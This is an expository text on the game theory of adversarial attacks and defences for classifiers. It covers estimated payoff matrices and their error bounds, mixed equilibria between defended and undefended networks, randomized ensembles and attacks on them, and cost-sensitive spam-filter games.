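Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that if every estimated payoff is within e of the true one, neither side can gain more than 2e by leaving the estimated equilibrium. If e is 0.2, for example, the uncalibrated maxi-min attack, estimated at 3.38, might yield 3.58, while the calibrated one, estimated at 3.39, might yield 3.19. The attacker would then gain 0.39 by switching to the uncalibrated attack. It could never gain more than 0.40, because the alternative's estimated payoff is no higher than that of the equilibrium attack,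 and each estimate can be off by at most 0.2.

The bound requires all 24 entries to be accurate at once. If each had an independent 5% chance of lying outside its interval, at least one would do so about 70% of the time. The usual remedy is the union bound, which divides the permitted 5% among the entries. If the errors are normally distributed, as Hartnett and colleagues assume, this makes each interval about 57% wider.

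Even with the wider intervals, the defender can't gain by leaving the equilibrium, at 95% confidence, and the attacker can gain at most about 0.37, by dropping calibration.

Without the assumption of normal errors, the guarantee is much weaker. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of games with estimated payoffs, gives the sample size that Hoeffding's inequality requires:

images per entry ≥ c² × ln(2 × number of entries / δ) / (2e²)

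Here c is the range of possible costs, and δ (delta) is the permitted chance of failure. With c = 200, 24 entries, δ = 5% and 45,000 images, e is about 1.75. An error that large would allow a gain of 3.5, which is more than the value of the game. Hoeffding's inequality is so cautious because it uses only the range, and must allow for the possibility that misses costing 200 are common. Bennett's inequality also uses the variance and brings e down to about 0.9. (This treats the variances implied by the published intervals as exact.)

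Such guarantees often overstate the problem. In one of the survey's examples, with two players, two options each and 20 samples per entry, the Bennett bound allowed payoff errors of up to 5.63, but the most a player could actually gain by leaving the estimated equilibrium was 0.01. A bootstrap came closer. It resamples the existing data with replacement, rebuilds the matrix and measures the possible gain again. Over 50 repetitions, the median gain was 0.16, and 95% of the gains were at most 0.72.

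A bootstrap would suit the RAND game. Each repetition would draw 45,000 images with replacement and recompute all the averages from that draw, which would preserve the correlations missing from the published figures. The share of repetitions with no pure equilibrium would then measure the uncertainty about the cost-targeted attack.

The value of the game is more certain than the strategies. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, list as a standard fact that raising the entries of a matrix game can't lower its value. The game's value is 3.22 when every entry is at the bottom of its widened interval and 3.61 when every entry is at the top. With 95% confidence, the true value for these 24 combinations therefore lies between 3.22 and 3.61, even if sampling error has hidden which attack is best or whether the equilibrium is pure.

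Xiang, Wang and Cai (2026), in *Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games*, let the payoff matrix depend on circumstances that both players can observe. Their example is hotel pricing, where the best price depends on the season as well as the rival's price. A classifier's payoffs may also depend on where it is used. If one clinic screens the general public and another sees only patients with symptoms, malignant scans are more common at the second, and the clinics may have different payoff matrices and equilibria. The RAND matrix averages over one fixed mix of images, 10% of them sensitive. More images from the same mix would not show how its solution changes with the share of sensitive images.

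### Options missing from the list

Sampling error applies only to the 24 combinations that the researchers tried. The contest also includes attacks and defences that they didn't try, and testing more images on the same 24 combinations wouldn't show how the untried ones would perform.

Adding a defence can't raise the value of the game, because the defender may ignore it. So a missing defence can only cause the value to be overstated. By the same reasoning, a missing attack can only cause it to be understated. If a game includes every possible attack but only some defences, its value is an upper bound on the value of the full contest:

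lowest over listed defences of the worst cost over all attacks ≥ lowest over all defences of the worst cost over all attacks

The lists here include mixtures of the options on them. If a game includes every defence but only some attacks, its value is a lower bound on the value of the full game. The RAND game leaves out options on both sides, so 3.39 is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

The matrix leaves out attacks with more than ten steps or with several targets per image, and defenders who abstain, retrain the network or use a higher temperature. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions may change with the strength of the attacks, the cost matrix and the classification problem.

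An equilibrium of a shortened game can also be a poor strategy in the full game, and adding options can make it worse. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measures this by exploitability, the total that the two players could gain if each chose a best response to the other from the full list. In the paper's example, each player starts with one option out of three, and the exploitability is 2. Each player then adds the best response to the other's option. The equilibrium of the enlarged game uses only the new options, and its exploitability is 4.

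McAleer and colleagues' remedy is to solve two games, each of which restricts one player to a short list of options and leaves the other free. This finds the safest mixture of the options on each list. In the example, it lowers the exploitability to 4/3, and adding options never raises it. The RAND defender could do the equivalent by testing the four prediction rules against the strongest attack anyone can construct on each, instead of against six attacks fixed in advance.

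The survey describes a systematic way to extend the lists, called the double oracle method:

1. Solve the game with the current lists.
2. Find each side's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy, searching among all possible options.
3. Add these responses to the lists and measure the new payoffs.
4. Stop when neither side can find a response that improves its result.

Starting from the RAND equilibrium, the attacker would search for the attack that does the most damage to a calibrated minimum-cost defender, and the defender would search for the best response to calibrated maxi-min images. This method reaches an equilibrium of the full game if the searches find the best responses, but here they might not, because neither PGD nor training is guaranteed to find them.

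Guessing the payoffs of an untested option is also risky. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* assumes that a player who switches to an unsimulated combination would get the highest possible payoff. Under the RAND cost matrix, the highest possible average cost is 24.5, so this method would assume that the attacker gains about 21 by switching to an untested attack. We can conclude almost nothing from that figure except that the attack needs testing.

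### A ceiling and a floor for the full contest

One defence missing from the payoff matrix can be evaluated without an experiment. A defender who ignores the images and always outputs the same sensitive label has a cost of 4.70 under every attack. Adding this row would not change the equilibrium, because both minimum-cost rows have lower costs in every column. But this cost also holds for attacks not yet invented, so the value of the full contest can't exceed 4.70, given this cost matrix and this mix of classes.

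García Trillos and García Trillos derive a lower bound that no classifier can beat. It depends on the data, the costs and the size of the allowed alterations, so it can be computed without training a network or running an attack.

In the two-class screening example, misclassifying a benign scan costs 5 and misclassifying a malignant one costs 200. A benign and a malignant scan conflict if the attacker can alter both into the same picture. Any classifier must then misclassify at least one of the two under attack or, if it answers at random, each of them some of the time. The lowest possible total cost is found by taking every set of scans that includes at least one from each conflicting pair, adding up the costs in each set, and choosing the smallest sum.

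Suppose one malignant scan conflicts with three benign ones. The best classifier gives up the three benign scans, for a total loss of 15, or an average of 3.75 across the four scans. Training cannot lower this loss. Giving up the malignant scan instead is worthwhile only if it conflicts with more than 40 benign scans that conflict with no other malignant scan.

With more than two classes, it may be possible to alter three or more images from different classes into the same picture, and the calculation has to consider every such group. García Trillos and García Trillos note that ignoring the larger groups makes the problem easier and still gives a valid lower bound, though possibly a looser one. In their tests, this shortcut lowered the bound only slightly when the allowed alterations were small.

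Those tests were small, one with 60 artificial points in a plane, in three classes, and the other with 200 images of the handwritten digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The floor rose with the size of the allowed alterations until every class could be made to look like every other. When the limit applied to each pixel separately, as it does in the RAND study, the floor rose in steps, because many pairs of images start to conflict at about the same alteration size. For large alterations of this kind, the solver failed to converge with the cross-entropy loss in the time allowed.

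None of the tests used a cost matrix, but ordinary error rates still give a lower bound on the average cost. Every error in the RAND matrix costs at least 1, so the average cost can't be lower than the error rate. For example, if no classifier can get below 8% errors under attack, the average cost is at least 0.08. This bound ignores the cost of 200 for a miss, so a calculation with the full matrix would usually give a higher one.

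For the RAND study's images and alterations, the floor is very likely zero, because alterations of that size almost never make photographs of different things conflict. The floor would rise if the attacker could make larger changes. If the attacker could turn every image into the same grey square, the input would give the classifier no information, and it could do no better than always output one sensitive label. The floor would then equal the ceiling, 4.70.

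At 16 levels per pixel, the value of the full contest therefore lies between about 0 and 4.70. Most of that range is below 3.39, but the defender would need a better network to reach those values, and the bound shows only that the images allow such a network.

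## When should either side randomise or hide its choice?

In the RAND game, neither side gains by randomising or hiding its choice. The defender could publish its prediction rule and the attacker could announce its attack, and the average cost would still be 3.39, because each choice is the best response to the other. But this equilibrium depends on a gap of only 0.14 between two attacks, which a slightly stronger version of one of them would close.

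### A hypothetical mixed equilibrium

Hartnett and colleagues found that, against minimum-cost prediction, the targeted attacks narrowed the gap with the maxi-min attack when given more PGD steps. Suppose better optimisation raised the damage that the cost-targeted attack does to a calibrated minimum-cost defender from 3.25 to 3.60. The 3.60 is hypothetical, but the other three entries below are measured. The attacker calibrates in both columns.

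| | cost-targeted | maxi-min |
|---|---|---|
| **minimum-cost** | 3.00 | 4.16 |
| **minimum-cost, calibrated** | 3.60 (hypothetical) | 3.39 |

The best responses now form a cycle. If the defender calibrates, the attacker prefers the cost-targeted attack, and the defender's best response is to stop calibrating. The attacker then prefers the maxi-min attack, and the defender's best response is to calibrate again.

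Let q be the probability that the defender leaves its probabilities uncalibrated. The two attacks do equal damage when

3.00q + 3.60(1 − q) = 4.16q + 3.39(1 − q),

which gives q = 0.21/1.37, or about 15%. Let p be the probability that the attacker uses the cost-targeted attack. The two rules cost the same when

3.00p + 4.16(1 − p) = 3.60p + 3.39(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.77/1.37, or about 56%. The value of the game is about 3.51.

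The defender gains little by mixing. Always calibrating keeps the cost to 3.60, and mixing lowers it by only 0.09. If the stronger attack doesn't exist, mixing lets the maxi-min attack inflict a cost of 3.51 instead of 3.39. Mixing is worthwhile only if the defender is at least 56% sure that the stronger attack exists.

The exact percentages shouldn't be taken too seriously either, because better optimisation would probably also raise the damage to the uncalibrated defender. If that damage rose by the same 0.35, the defender should skip calibration 21% of the time, the attacker should use the cost-targeted attack 75% of the time, and the value of the game would be 3.55.

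A defender who mixes two rules picks one of them at random for each image. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) makes the same point about a defender placing sensors, where each random draw selects one complete configuration. Here the defender would use a temperature of 1 for 15% of images and 1.124 for the rest. Blending the rules by using 1.1 for every image would be a new pure strategy, and nobody has measured its row of the payoff matrix.

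### Linear programming for larger games

In a larger game, it isn't obvious in advance which options the players should use at all. Linear programming settles this. Write M(i, j) for the average cost when the defender uses rule i and the attacker uses attack j, and q(i) for the probability of rule i. The defender solves:

minimise v, subject to

- sum over i of q(i) × M(i, j) ≤ v, for every attack j
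- sum over i of q(i) = 1, with every q(i) ≥ 0.

Each inequality limits the average damage from one attack to v, so the solution is the mixture with the lowest guaranteed limit across all attacks. The RAND game would have five unknowns (four probabilities and v) and six such inequalities. The attacker's programme maximises the average damage guaranteed against every rule. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes that solving either programme is enough. The two have the same optimal value, and standard software reports the other side's probabilities along with the solution.

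The programme needs no inequalities for mixed attacks, because a mixed attack's damage is an average over pure attacks and can't exceed that of the best one. The same fact makes a proposed equilibrium easy to check. In the hypothetical game, the four attacks left out of the table do at most 3.40 damage against the defender's mixture, and the attacker's mixture does nearly 11 against maximum-probability prediction. Neither side would use an omitted option, so the two-by-two solution also solves the full game.

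### Defended and undefended networks

Fenaux and colleagues give measured examples of mixed equilibria. They study black-box attackers, who craft images on a substitute network, or surrogate. The defender chooses between deploying an ordinary network and one defended against adversarial examples, and the attacker chooses between the same two types for the surrogate.

The experiment covered nine attacks and 181 networks, 18 of which served as surrogates. The rest were targets, with 12 undefended and 66 defended for CIFAR-10, and 68 undefended and 17 defended for ImageNet. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. The payoff is the share of images that the target mislabels, averaged over all targets of the same kind, so every error counts equally.

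One of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, is a multi-step relative of the fast gradient sign method, designed to transfer between networks. Its results on ImageNet, in per cent, were:

| | undefended surrogate | defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| **undefended target** | 58.16 | 34.84 |
| **defended target** | 30.01 | 36.41 |

The attacker does better, and the defender worse, when their choices match, so both randomise in equilibrium. The defender deploys an undefended network 21.53% of the time and the attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time. With these strategies, the target mislabels 36.07% of images.

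A defender may sometimes do better to leave its network undefended, mostly because undefended networks are more accurate when there is no attack. They mislabelled 24.22% of unaltered images, against 28.34% for the defended networks. Images made on a defended surrogate added 10.62 points to the first figure and 8.07 to the second, so the undefended networks were easier to fool and came out ahead only because they started out more accurate. A defender with a defended network as accurate as an undefended one might therefore have no reason to mix the two. The averages under attack, over 68 networks and 17 networks, differ by only 1.57 points, so the ranking may not hold for the particular networks a real defender chooses between.

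On CIFAR-10, the same attack leads to a pure equilibrium because the defended targets did better against both kinds of surrogate, though only by 29.47% to 29.82% when the surrogate was also defended.

### Moving first

So far, both players have chosen without seeing the other's choice. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. Fenaux and colleagues use this game to model a defender who reveals whether its network is defended.

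In the ImageNet example, if the defender reveals an undefended network, the attacker responds with an undefended surrogate and the network mislabels 58.16% of images. If the defender reveals a defended network, the attacker responds with a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. Revealing the defended network is therefore better for the defender, but the error rate is still 0.34 points higher than in the simultaneous game. The attacker would also do worse by going first. Its best choice to reveal is the defended surrogate, to which the defender responds with an undefended network, and the error rate drops to 34.84%.

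Revealing its choice hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, five on CIFAR-10 and six on ImageNet. The loss ranged from 0.02 to 1.04 points and was largest for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. In the other seven, the game had a pure equilibrium, and revealing the choice caused no loss.

A real attacker would also choose among the nine attacks. With that choice added, the CIFAR-10 game has a pure equilibrium. On ImageNet, the attacker uses VNI-FGSM on a defended surrogate 95.82% of the time and OPS on an undefended one the rest of the time. The defender now leaves its network undefended only 11.73% of the time, and it loses 0.18 points if it reveals its choice.

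The range of surrogates available to the attacker has a much larger effect than these. Earlier evaluations used only undefended surrogates. Allowing defended ones as well raised the equilibrium error rate by 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet.

A defender can publish how often it uses each network without raising its error rate, as long as it keeps each draw secret. If it announced that it uses an undefended network 21.53% of the time, it would still hold the error rate to 36.07%, because that mixture guarantees the figure against an attacker who knows it. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, but the leader in their game can only commit to a pure strategy. The extra 0.34 points of error therefore come from revealing the draw. Secrecy without randomising wouldn't help, since an attacker would expect a defended network and use a defended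 surrogate.

### Choosing among all possible classifiers

If the defender can train any classifier and the attacker can make any small alteration, the defender has infinitely many options, so von Neumann's theorem no longer guarantees an equilibrium.

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that this larger game has no pure equilibrium if the attacker incurs even a small penalty for altering inputs. The two sides' best responses form another cycle. Suppose a classifier labels everything to the right of some boundary "malignant" and everything to the left "benign". The best attack moves the malignant inputs just right of the boundary to the left, and the benign inputs just left of it to the right. It leaves the rest alone, since altering them would incur the penalty for no gain. The strip just right of the boundary now contains only benign inputs, and the strip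 just left of it only malignant ones, so the defender should swap the two strips' labels. The old attack then fails, and the attacker has to change it.

(The penalty counts as a gain for the defender, which keeps the game zero-sum. This doesn't affect which classifier is best against a given attack, because the penalty depends only on the attack.)

Without the penalty for altering inputs, a pure equilibrium can exist in which the attacker pushes every input as far as possible towards the boundary, even where this achieves nothing, and the defender has no reason to move the boundary. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium trivial because it depends on an attacker who will make useless alterations.

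The paper then proves that randomising helps. Given any classifier, the defender can train a second one that is the best response to the best attack on the first. Using the first most of the time and the second occasionally gives a lower error rate under the worst attack, after the penalty, than using the first alone. In the paper's illustration, an attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on eight points. Moving the boundary prevents five of these attacks but creates four new ones, leaving seven. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the ordinary classifier and one that responds to the attack halves the success of six old attacks and creates three new ones that work half the time, for an average of 6.5. The theorem guarantees some improvement, but not how much.

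*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) showed that the randomised game has at least an approximate equilibrium, which had been an open question. The attacker can randomise too, sending the same input to different places with set probabilities. For any margin, however small, the defender has a mixture of classifiers whose worst-case loss is within that margin of what the attacker can guarantee. The equilibrium is exact if the defender mixes a finite set of classifiers. The proof requires a bounded loss and a mild continuity condition, so it should cover a cost matrix, provided that ties between labels count against the defender.

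In their example, inputs lie on a line. Half are benign and sit at 0, and the other half are malignant, split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier labels everything below −0.5 malignant, and another labels everything above 0.5 malignant. Each mislabels a quarter of the inputs without an attack and all of them under attack. If the defender chooses between the two by tossing a fair coin, the error rate under attack falls to 75%, because the attacker has to move a benign input either left or right, and only one classifier mislabels it in each case. If the attacker always moved benign inputs to the right, the defender could use the first classifier and err only half the time, so the attacker should also choose the direction by tossing a coin.

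A classifier that labelled every input "benign" would also be wrong only half the time, whatever the attacker did. So the example shows that mixing can beat either of the two classifiers in the mixture, but not that it beats every deterministic classifier.

Meunier and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows the defender's mixture gains nothing by randomising, because for each input some fixed alteration does as much damage as any random one. The attacker needs randomness only when the defender could otherwise anticipate the attack and adapt to it.

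The defender doesn't always need to randomise either. An ideal deterministic classifier is robust if the classes are far enough apart, as they very likely are on ImageNet. Randomising can help there only because the networks people know how to train are imperfect.

### An equilibrium between a gradient attack and smoothing

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) finds an explicit equilibrium by restricting the game. The classifier is fixed and has two classes. The attacker and defender simultaneously add small alterations to the input, with the same limit on length. The attacker knows the original input and can tailor its alteration to it. The defender doesn't know the original input, so each of its pure strategies applies the same alteration to every input.

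If the decision boundary is flat near every input, the attacker can do no better than the fast gradient method, which moves the input straight towards the boundary as far as allowed. The defender's best response is to find the alterations that protect the largest share of inputs from this attack and pick one at random. Pal and Vidal call this a form of randomised smoothing, though it uses neither Gaussian noise nor a majority vote.

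They tested the attack and defence on 45 two-class problems from MNIST. The attack cut average accuracy from 99.9% to 53.3%, and the defence raised it to 71.2%. The defence raised accuracy from 71.9% to 94.0% against PGD, the weaker attack in this model. They flattened each network's boundary to fit the assumption before testing, so these figures don't measure how well the defence protects the original network.

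The randomness is unnecessary, because always using one of the best alterations works equally well. With a single input variable, adding a constant to every input is the same as moving the decision threshold. The equilibrium defence is then close to what a cost-sensitive classifier does, except that it moves the threshold to protect the most inputs instead of the costliest.

### Do trained mixtures hold up?

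Pinot and colleagues turned their proof into a training method. They trained one network on adversarial examples, then a second in the ordinary way on images altered to fool the first. The defender used the first network for 80% of images and the second for 20%. On CIFAR-10, the mixture was 55% accurate under a 100-step PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for an adversarially trained network alone.

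The improvement didn't hold up against a better attack. The adapted PGD followed the gradient of the average loss over the two networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, show why following that gradient can fail. Suppose moving an image north would fool one network and moving it east would fool the other. The average gradient points north-east, and moving the image that way may fool neither network within the allowed distance. Their attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time, looks for a change that fools the current one, and keeps it only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise.

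They retrained the mixture with several kinds of network. With one kind on CIFAR-10, the mixture's accuracy was 61.1% under the adapted PGD and 40.7% under ARC, while the first network alone scored 45.7% under PGD. On ImageNet the corresponding figures were 35.9%, 19.5% and 24.3%. When they varied the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy with ARC, using only the first network was always best. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) reached a similar result with a different attack, which averages the networks' probabilities instead of their raw scores. This attack cut the mixture's accuracy from 60.72% to 37.37%.

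This doesn't refute the theorem, which requires the second classifier to be an exact best response. Ordinary training gives no such guarantee.

With two networks and equal costs, a simple test determines whether a mixture helps against an attacker who knows the probabilities. Let c be the share of images on which the attacker can fool each network, but not both with the same alteration. Let g be the difference between the two networks' error rates under attack. If c is greater than g, choosing between the networks with a fair coin is better than always using the stronger one. If c is smaller, the defender should never use the weaker network. Suppose the attacker can fool the stronger network on 55% of images and the weaker one on all of them, so g is 45%. Out of every 100 images, the attacker can then fool both networks on 55, and mixing helps only if more than 45 of those require a different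 alteration for each network. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for mixtures to help, and efficient ways to find the best probabilities.

Networks that resist each other's adversarial examples may still share weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained to differ from one another. Each was about 87% accurate on images made to fool one of the others. If no alteration could fool more than one network, choosing among the three at random would give the right label at least two thirds of the time on images that all three normally label correctly. Under the ARC attack, random choice was only 14.88% accurate, so on most images one alteration must have fooled at least two networks. Fenaux and colleagues suggest mixing defences when attacks transfer poorly between them. That could work against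 an attacker who has only a surrogate, but low transfer is poor evidence of safety against one who has all the networks.

Other methods train the networks and the probabilities together. Meunier and colleagues alternate between training each network on attacks against the current mixture and shifting probability towards the networks that withstand those attacks. On CIFAR-10 this beat standard adversarial training by a little over one percentage point, but training two networks took about four times as long as training one. They evaluated the mixture with a version of PGD adapted to randomised classifiers rather than with ARC, which might reduce or remove the gain.

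Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) randomise both sides in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*. The attacker adds random noise to each gradient step, and the defender multiplies each network's probability by a factor that shrinks as that network's loss grows. They prove that an idealised version, in which both sides adjust continuously, approaches a mixed equilibrium with an error that falls in inverse proportion to the running time. The proof doesn't cover the practical algorithm, which takes finite steps and uses a limited number of networks.

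### Leaked draws and repeated attempts

Choosing a classifier at random protects the defender only if the attacker must commit to an attack before the classifier is drawn. Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore assume that the draw doesn't depend on the input and that no attacker can tamper with it.

If the attacker can see the draw, mixing is worse than never mixing. In the ImageNet example, the attacker would match the defender's choice every time, and the error rate would be 0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41, or about 41.1%, compared with 36.41% from always using a defended network. The defender would thus risk 4.7 percentage points to gain 0.34, and mixing stops being worthwhile if more than about 7% of the draws leak. The hypothetical RAND mixture tolerates more leaks. If the attacker saw every draw, the cost would be 3.69 instead of the 3.60 from always calibrating, so mixing would still be better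 with nearly half the draws leaked.

Repeated attempts also weaken randomisation. Suppose a spammer needs one message to get through, and each message fools only one of two filters, which the defender chooses between with a fair coin each time. The first attempt succeeds half the time, but the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 97%. With enough attempts, an attacker can exploit the weakest option in the mixture, however rarely the defender uses it. A defender who deploys an undefended network 21.53% of the time has a 91% chance of using it at least once in ten attempts. Limiting the number of attempts helps, and Fenaux and colleagues assume that the attacker interacts with the target only to deliver the finished image. That may be realistic for a medical scan that a hospital reads once.

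Reusing the same draw whenever the same image returns would stop exact repeats, but the attacker could change one pixel and get a new draw. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes fixing a number of draws in advance and always outputting their majority vote. This makes the classifier deterministic, and with enough draws its loss under attack stays closely related to that of the randomised one. The paper also favours determinism because, in critical decisions, the same input should always get the same label. Under the hypothetical RAND mixture, two identical scans could get different diagnoses.

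But a vote doesn't preserve the advantage of an uneven mixture. If the defender calibrates 85% of the time, the calibrated rule will win almost every vote, so the defender is in effect always calibrating, at a cost of 3.60.

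## What if the two sides value errors differently or do not know each other's costs?

The games so far have mostly assumed that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, but few real attackers fit this assumption. A spammer wants messages delivered and doesn't care how many legitimate emails the filter discards. A fraudster wants money and gives up when the attempts cost more than they bring in.

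### A guarantee that ignores the attacker's aims

The defender's minimax strategy works against all of these attackers. In the RAND game, calibrated minimum-cost prediction has a cost of at most 3.39 per image under any of the six attacks. This limit depends only on the defender's own costs in one row of the payoff matrix, so it holds whether the attacker wants to do harm, wants something else or picks attacks at random. The defender needs to know which attacks are possible, but not which ones the attacker prefers.

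The zero-sum assumption adds that the attacker will actually choose the attack that is worst for the defender, so the defender can't expect a better outcome. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, object that this assumption is too pessimistic and leads to worse defences than necessary.

In the RAND figures, preparing for the worst case can raise the defender's cost by 0.25 per image. Suppose the attacker wants as many wrong labels as possible, however harmless. Against minimum-cost prediction, this attacker prefers the calibrated cost-targeted attack to the calibrated maxi-min attack, because it causes more errors whether or not the defender calibrates. A defender who knew this would skip calibration and incur a cost of 3.00 per image, while one who prepares for the worst calibrates and incurs 3.25. If the defender skips calibration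 and is wrong about the attacker, the cost rises to 4.16.

A model can also be too pessimistic about the attacker's means. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, give the example of a homeowner who lies to a surveyor about the distance to the nearest station. If the house is 4 km away, the best lie in theory is that it stands next to the station, but the surveyor would notice. Their model therefore requires the altered data to stay similar to the original, much as the RAND study keeps its attacker inside a box. It is still pessimistic about the attacker's aims, because it assumes that if several lies serve the homeowner equally well, the homeowner will choose the one that hurts the surveyor most.

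### The spam-filter game of 2004

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave the two sides separate accounts from the start. Their game has a cost-sensitive spam filter and a cost-sensitive spammer, with these utilities (higher is better for the player concerned):

| | spam blocked | honest message blocked | spam delivered | honest message delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
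| **spammer** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| **filter** | 1 | −10, −100 or −1,000 | −1 | 1 |

Blocking an honest message is the filter's worst error, but the spammer gains nothing from it. The spammer also has costs, which in the simplest version are 1 for each word added to a message. Adding up to 20 words is therefore worthwhile if it gets the message through.

The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which weighs each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in honest mail, adds up the weights, and combines the total with how common spam is. With a penalty of 10, it should block a message only if the message is more than (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as honest mail, that is, if the probability of spam is above about 85%. A penalty of 1,000 raises that threshold to 99.8%.

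The spammer's best plan is to add the most innocent-looking words, one at a time, until the message's score drops below the threshold. If that would take too many words, the spammer sends the message unaltered.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for this. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages whose lowest-cost disguise would be that message. A message that falls just below the old threshold and contains several words strongly associated with legitimate mail now looks suspicious. A message above the old threshold that a spammer could easily have disguised is probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it.

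They tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 honest messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With a penalty of 10, the results were as follows. (The utilities in the last column are calculated from the error counts, and the highest possible value is 1.)

| filter and attack | spam missed | honest messages blocked | average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ordinary filter, no attack** | 94 | 2 | 0.93 |
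| **ordinary filter, added words** | 481 | 2 | 0.66 |
| **adversary-aware filter, added words** | 93 | 0 | 0.94 |
| **ordinary filter, synonyms** | 408 | 2 | 0.71 |
| **adversary-aware filter, synonyms** | 164 | 1 | 0.88 |

Adding words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, and the adversary-aware filter undid all that damage. It undid less of the damage when the spammer replaced words with synonyms.

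These results come from one move by each side, and they make the filter look better than it is. The spammer believes it faces the ordinary filter, while the new filter is built with exact knowledge of the spammer's plan and budget. A spammer with a budget of 30 words would produce disguises that this filter's model rules out. Dalvi and colleagues admit that neither side is likely to know the other's parameters in practice, though they think a rough guess is plausible.

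When the game continued, it never settled, and the filter's utility in the added-words version alternated between two values. This happened because the spammer kept switching words. In one round, the spammer fills messages with the most innocent words. The next filter learns from those messages and stops treating the words as innocent, so the spammer switches to others. The original words then appear mostly in honest mail again, so the filter after that treats them as innocent and the spammer goes back to them. Each side is always responding to the other's last move, as in the best-response cycles of games without a pure equilibrium.

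Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, and left the general case open. They expected little from equilibrium strategies, which assume an opponent who plays optimally, and wrote that against any other opponent "standard game theory gives no guidance on how to play". This criticism is fair for games in general but too harsh for the minimax strategy, whose guarantee holds even if the opponent plays badly.

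### Weighing the gain against the risk of detection

Dritsoula and colleagues looked for the equilibrium of a game in which an agent is an attacker with probability p and an ordinary user otherwise. The attacker chooses an attack with reward R and keeps R even if the defender detects the attack, but incurs a cost when detected. The defender loses what the attacker gains and also incurs a cost for every ordinary user it flags. The game is not zero-sum because the attacker gains nothing from these false alarms.

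A small invented example shows what the equilibrium looks like. Attacks come in three sizes, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Detection costs the attacker 4, a false alarm costs the defender 2, and one agent in five is an attacker. Ordinary users sometimes behave in ways that look like each size of attack:

| size | share of ordinary users | share of attackers | chance that the defender flags it | attacker's average payoff |
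|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 60% | 20% | 0% | 1 |
| **2** | 30% | 60% | 25% | 1 |
| **3** | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1 |

The defender gets these chances by drawing a threshold at random. It flags sizes 2 and 3 a quarter of the time, only size 3 another quarter, and nothing the other half. Every size then earns the attacker the same average payoff. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender needs only thresholds on the attacker's reward. Except at the ends of the range, each threshold's probability is the step in reward divided by the detection cost, here 1/4.

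The attackers copy the ordinary users, so both groups choose size 2 three times as often as size 3. Out of 100 agents, 12 attackers and 24 ordinary users show size 2, so the defender gains 12 × 4 = 48 and loses 24 × 2 = 48 by flagging that size. The defender is therefore indifferent to flagging it and has no reason to change its mixture.

This isn't a zero-sum game, but it can be solved as one. Adding the defender's false-alarm cost to the attacker's payoff makes the payoffs sum to zero. The attacker's choices stay the same, because that cost depends only on the defender's rule and the ordinary users. The defender's mixture therefore has the minimax guarantee. Dritsoula and colleagues thus ended up with a zero-sum game, and their objection applies better to models that leave detection and false alarms out of the payoffs than to the zero-sum form.

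The paper discusses the limits of its model. In the model, attackers keep their reward even when they are detected. This fits a malicious app that makes money before the store removes it better than it fits spam, which earns nothing if a filter blocks it. The detection cost also has to be the same for every attack, which rules out fines that grow with the size of a tax fraud, and the defender has to gain as much from it as the attacker loses.

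### When different payoffs still act like a zero-sum game

More generally, a game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game if, for some positive number λ (lambda),

defender's payoff + λ × attacker's payoff

is the sum of a part that depends only on the defender's choice and a part that depends only on the attacker's. Neither side can change the part that depends on the other's choice, so each side behaves as if the two were directly opposed.

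*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* proves a version of this for attackers who can strike several targets at once. Detecting an attack on a target changes both the defender's payoff and the attacker's. If the ratio of these two changes is the same for every target, the attacker's payoff in every equilibrium is the lowest that any defence can enforce.

In the screening example, a missed tumour costs the defender 200 and a false alarm costs 5. An attacker who gains 40 from a miss and 1 from a false alarm meets the condition, because the defender's cost is 5 times the attacker's gain for both errors. An attacker who gains 10 from any error doesn't meet it, because the ratios are 20 and 0.5. If the attacker can strike only one target at a time, the result holds even when the ratios differ.

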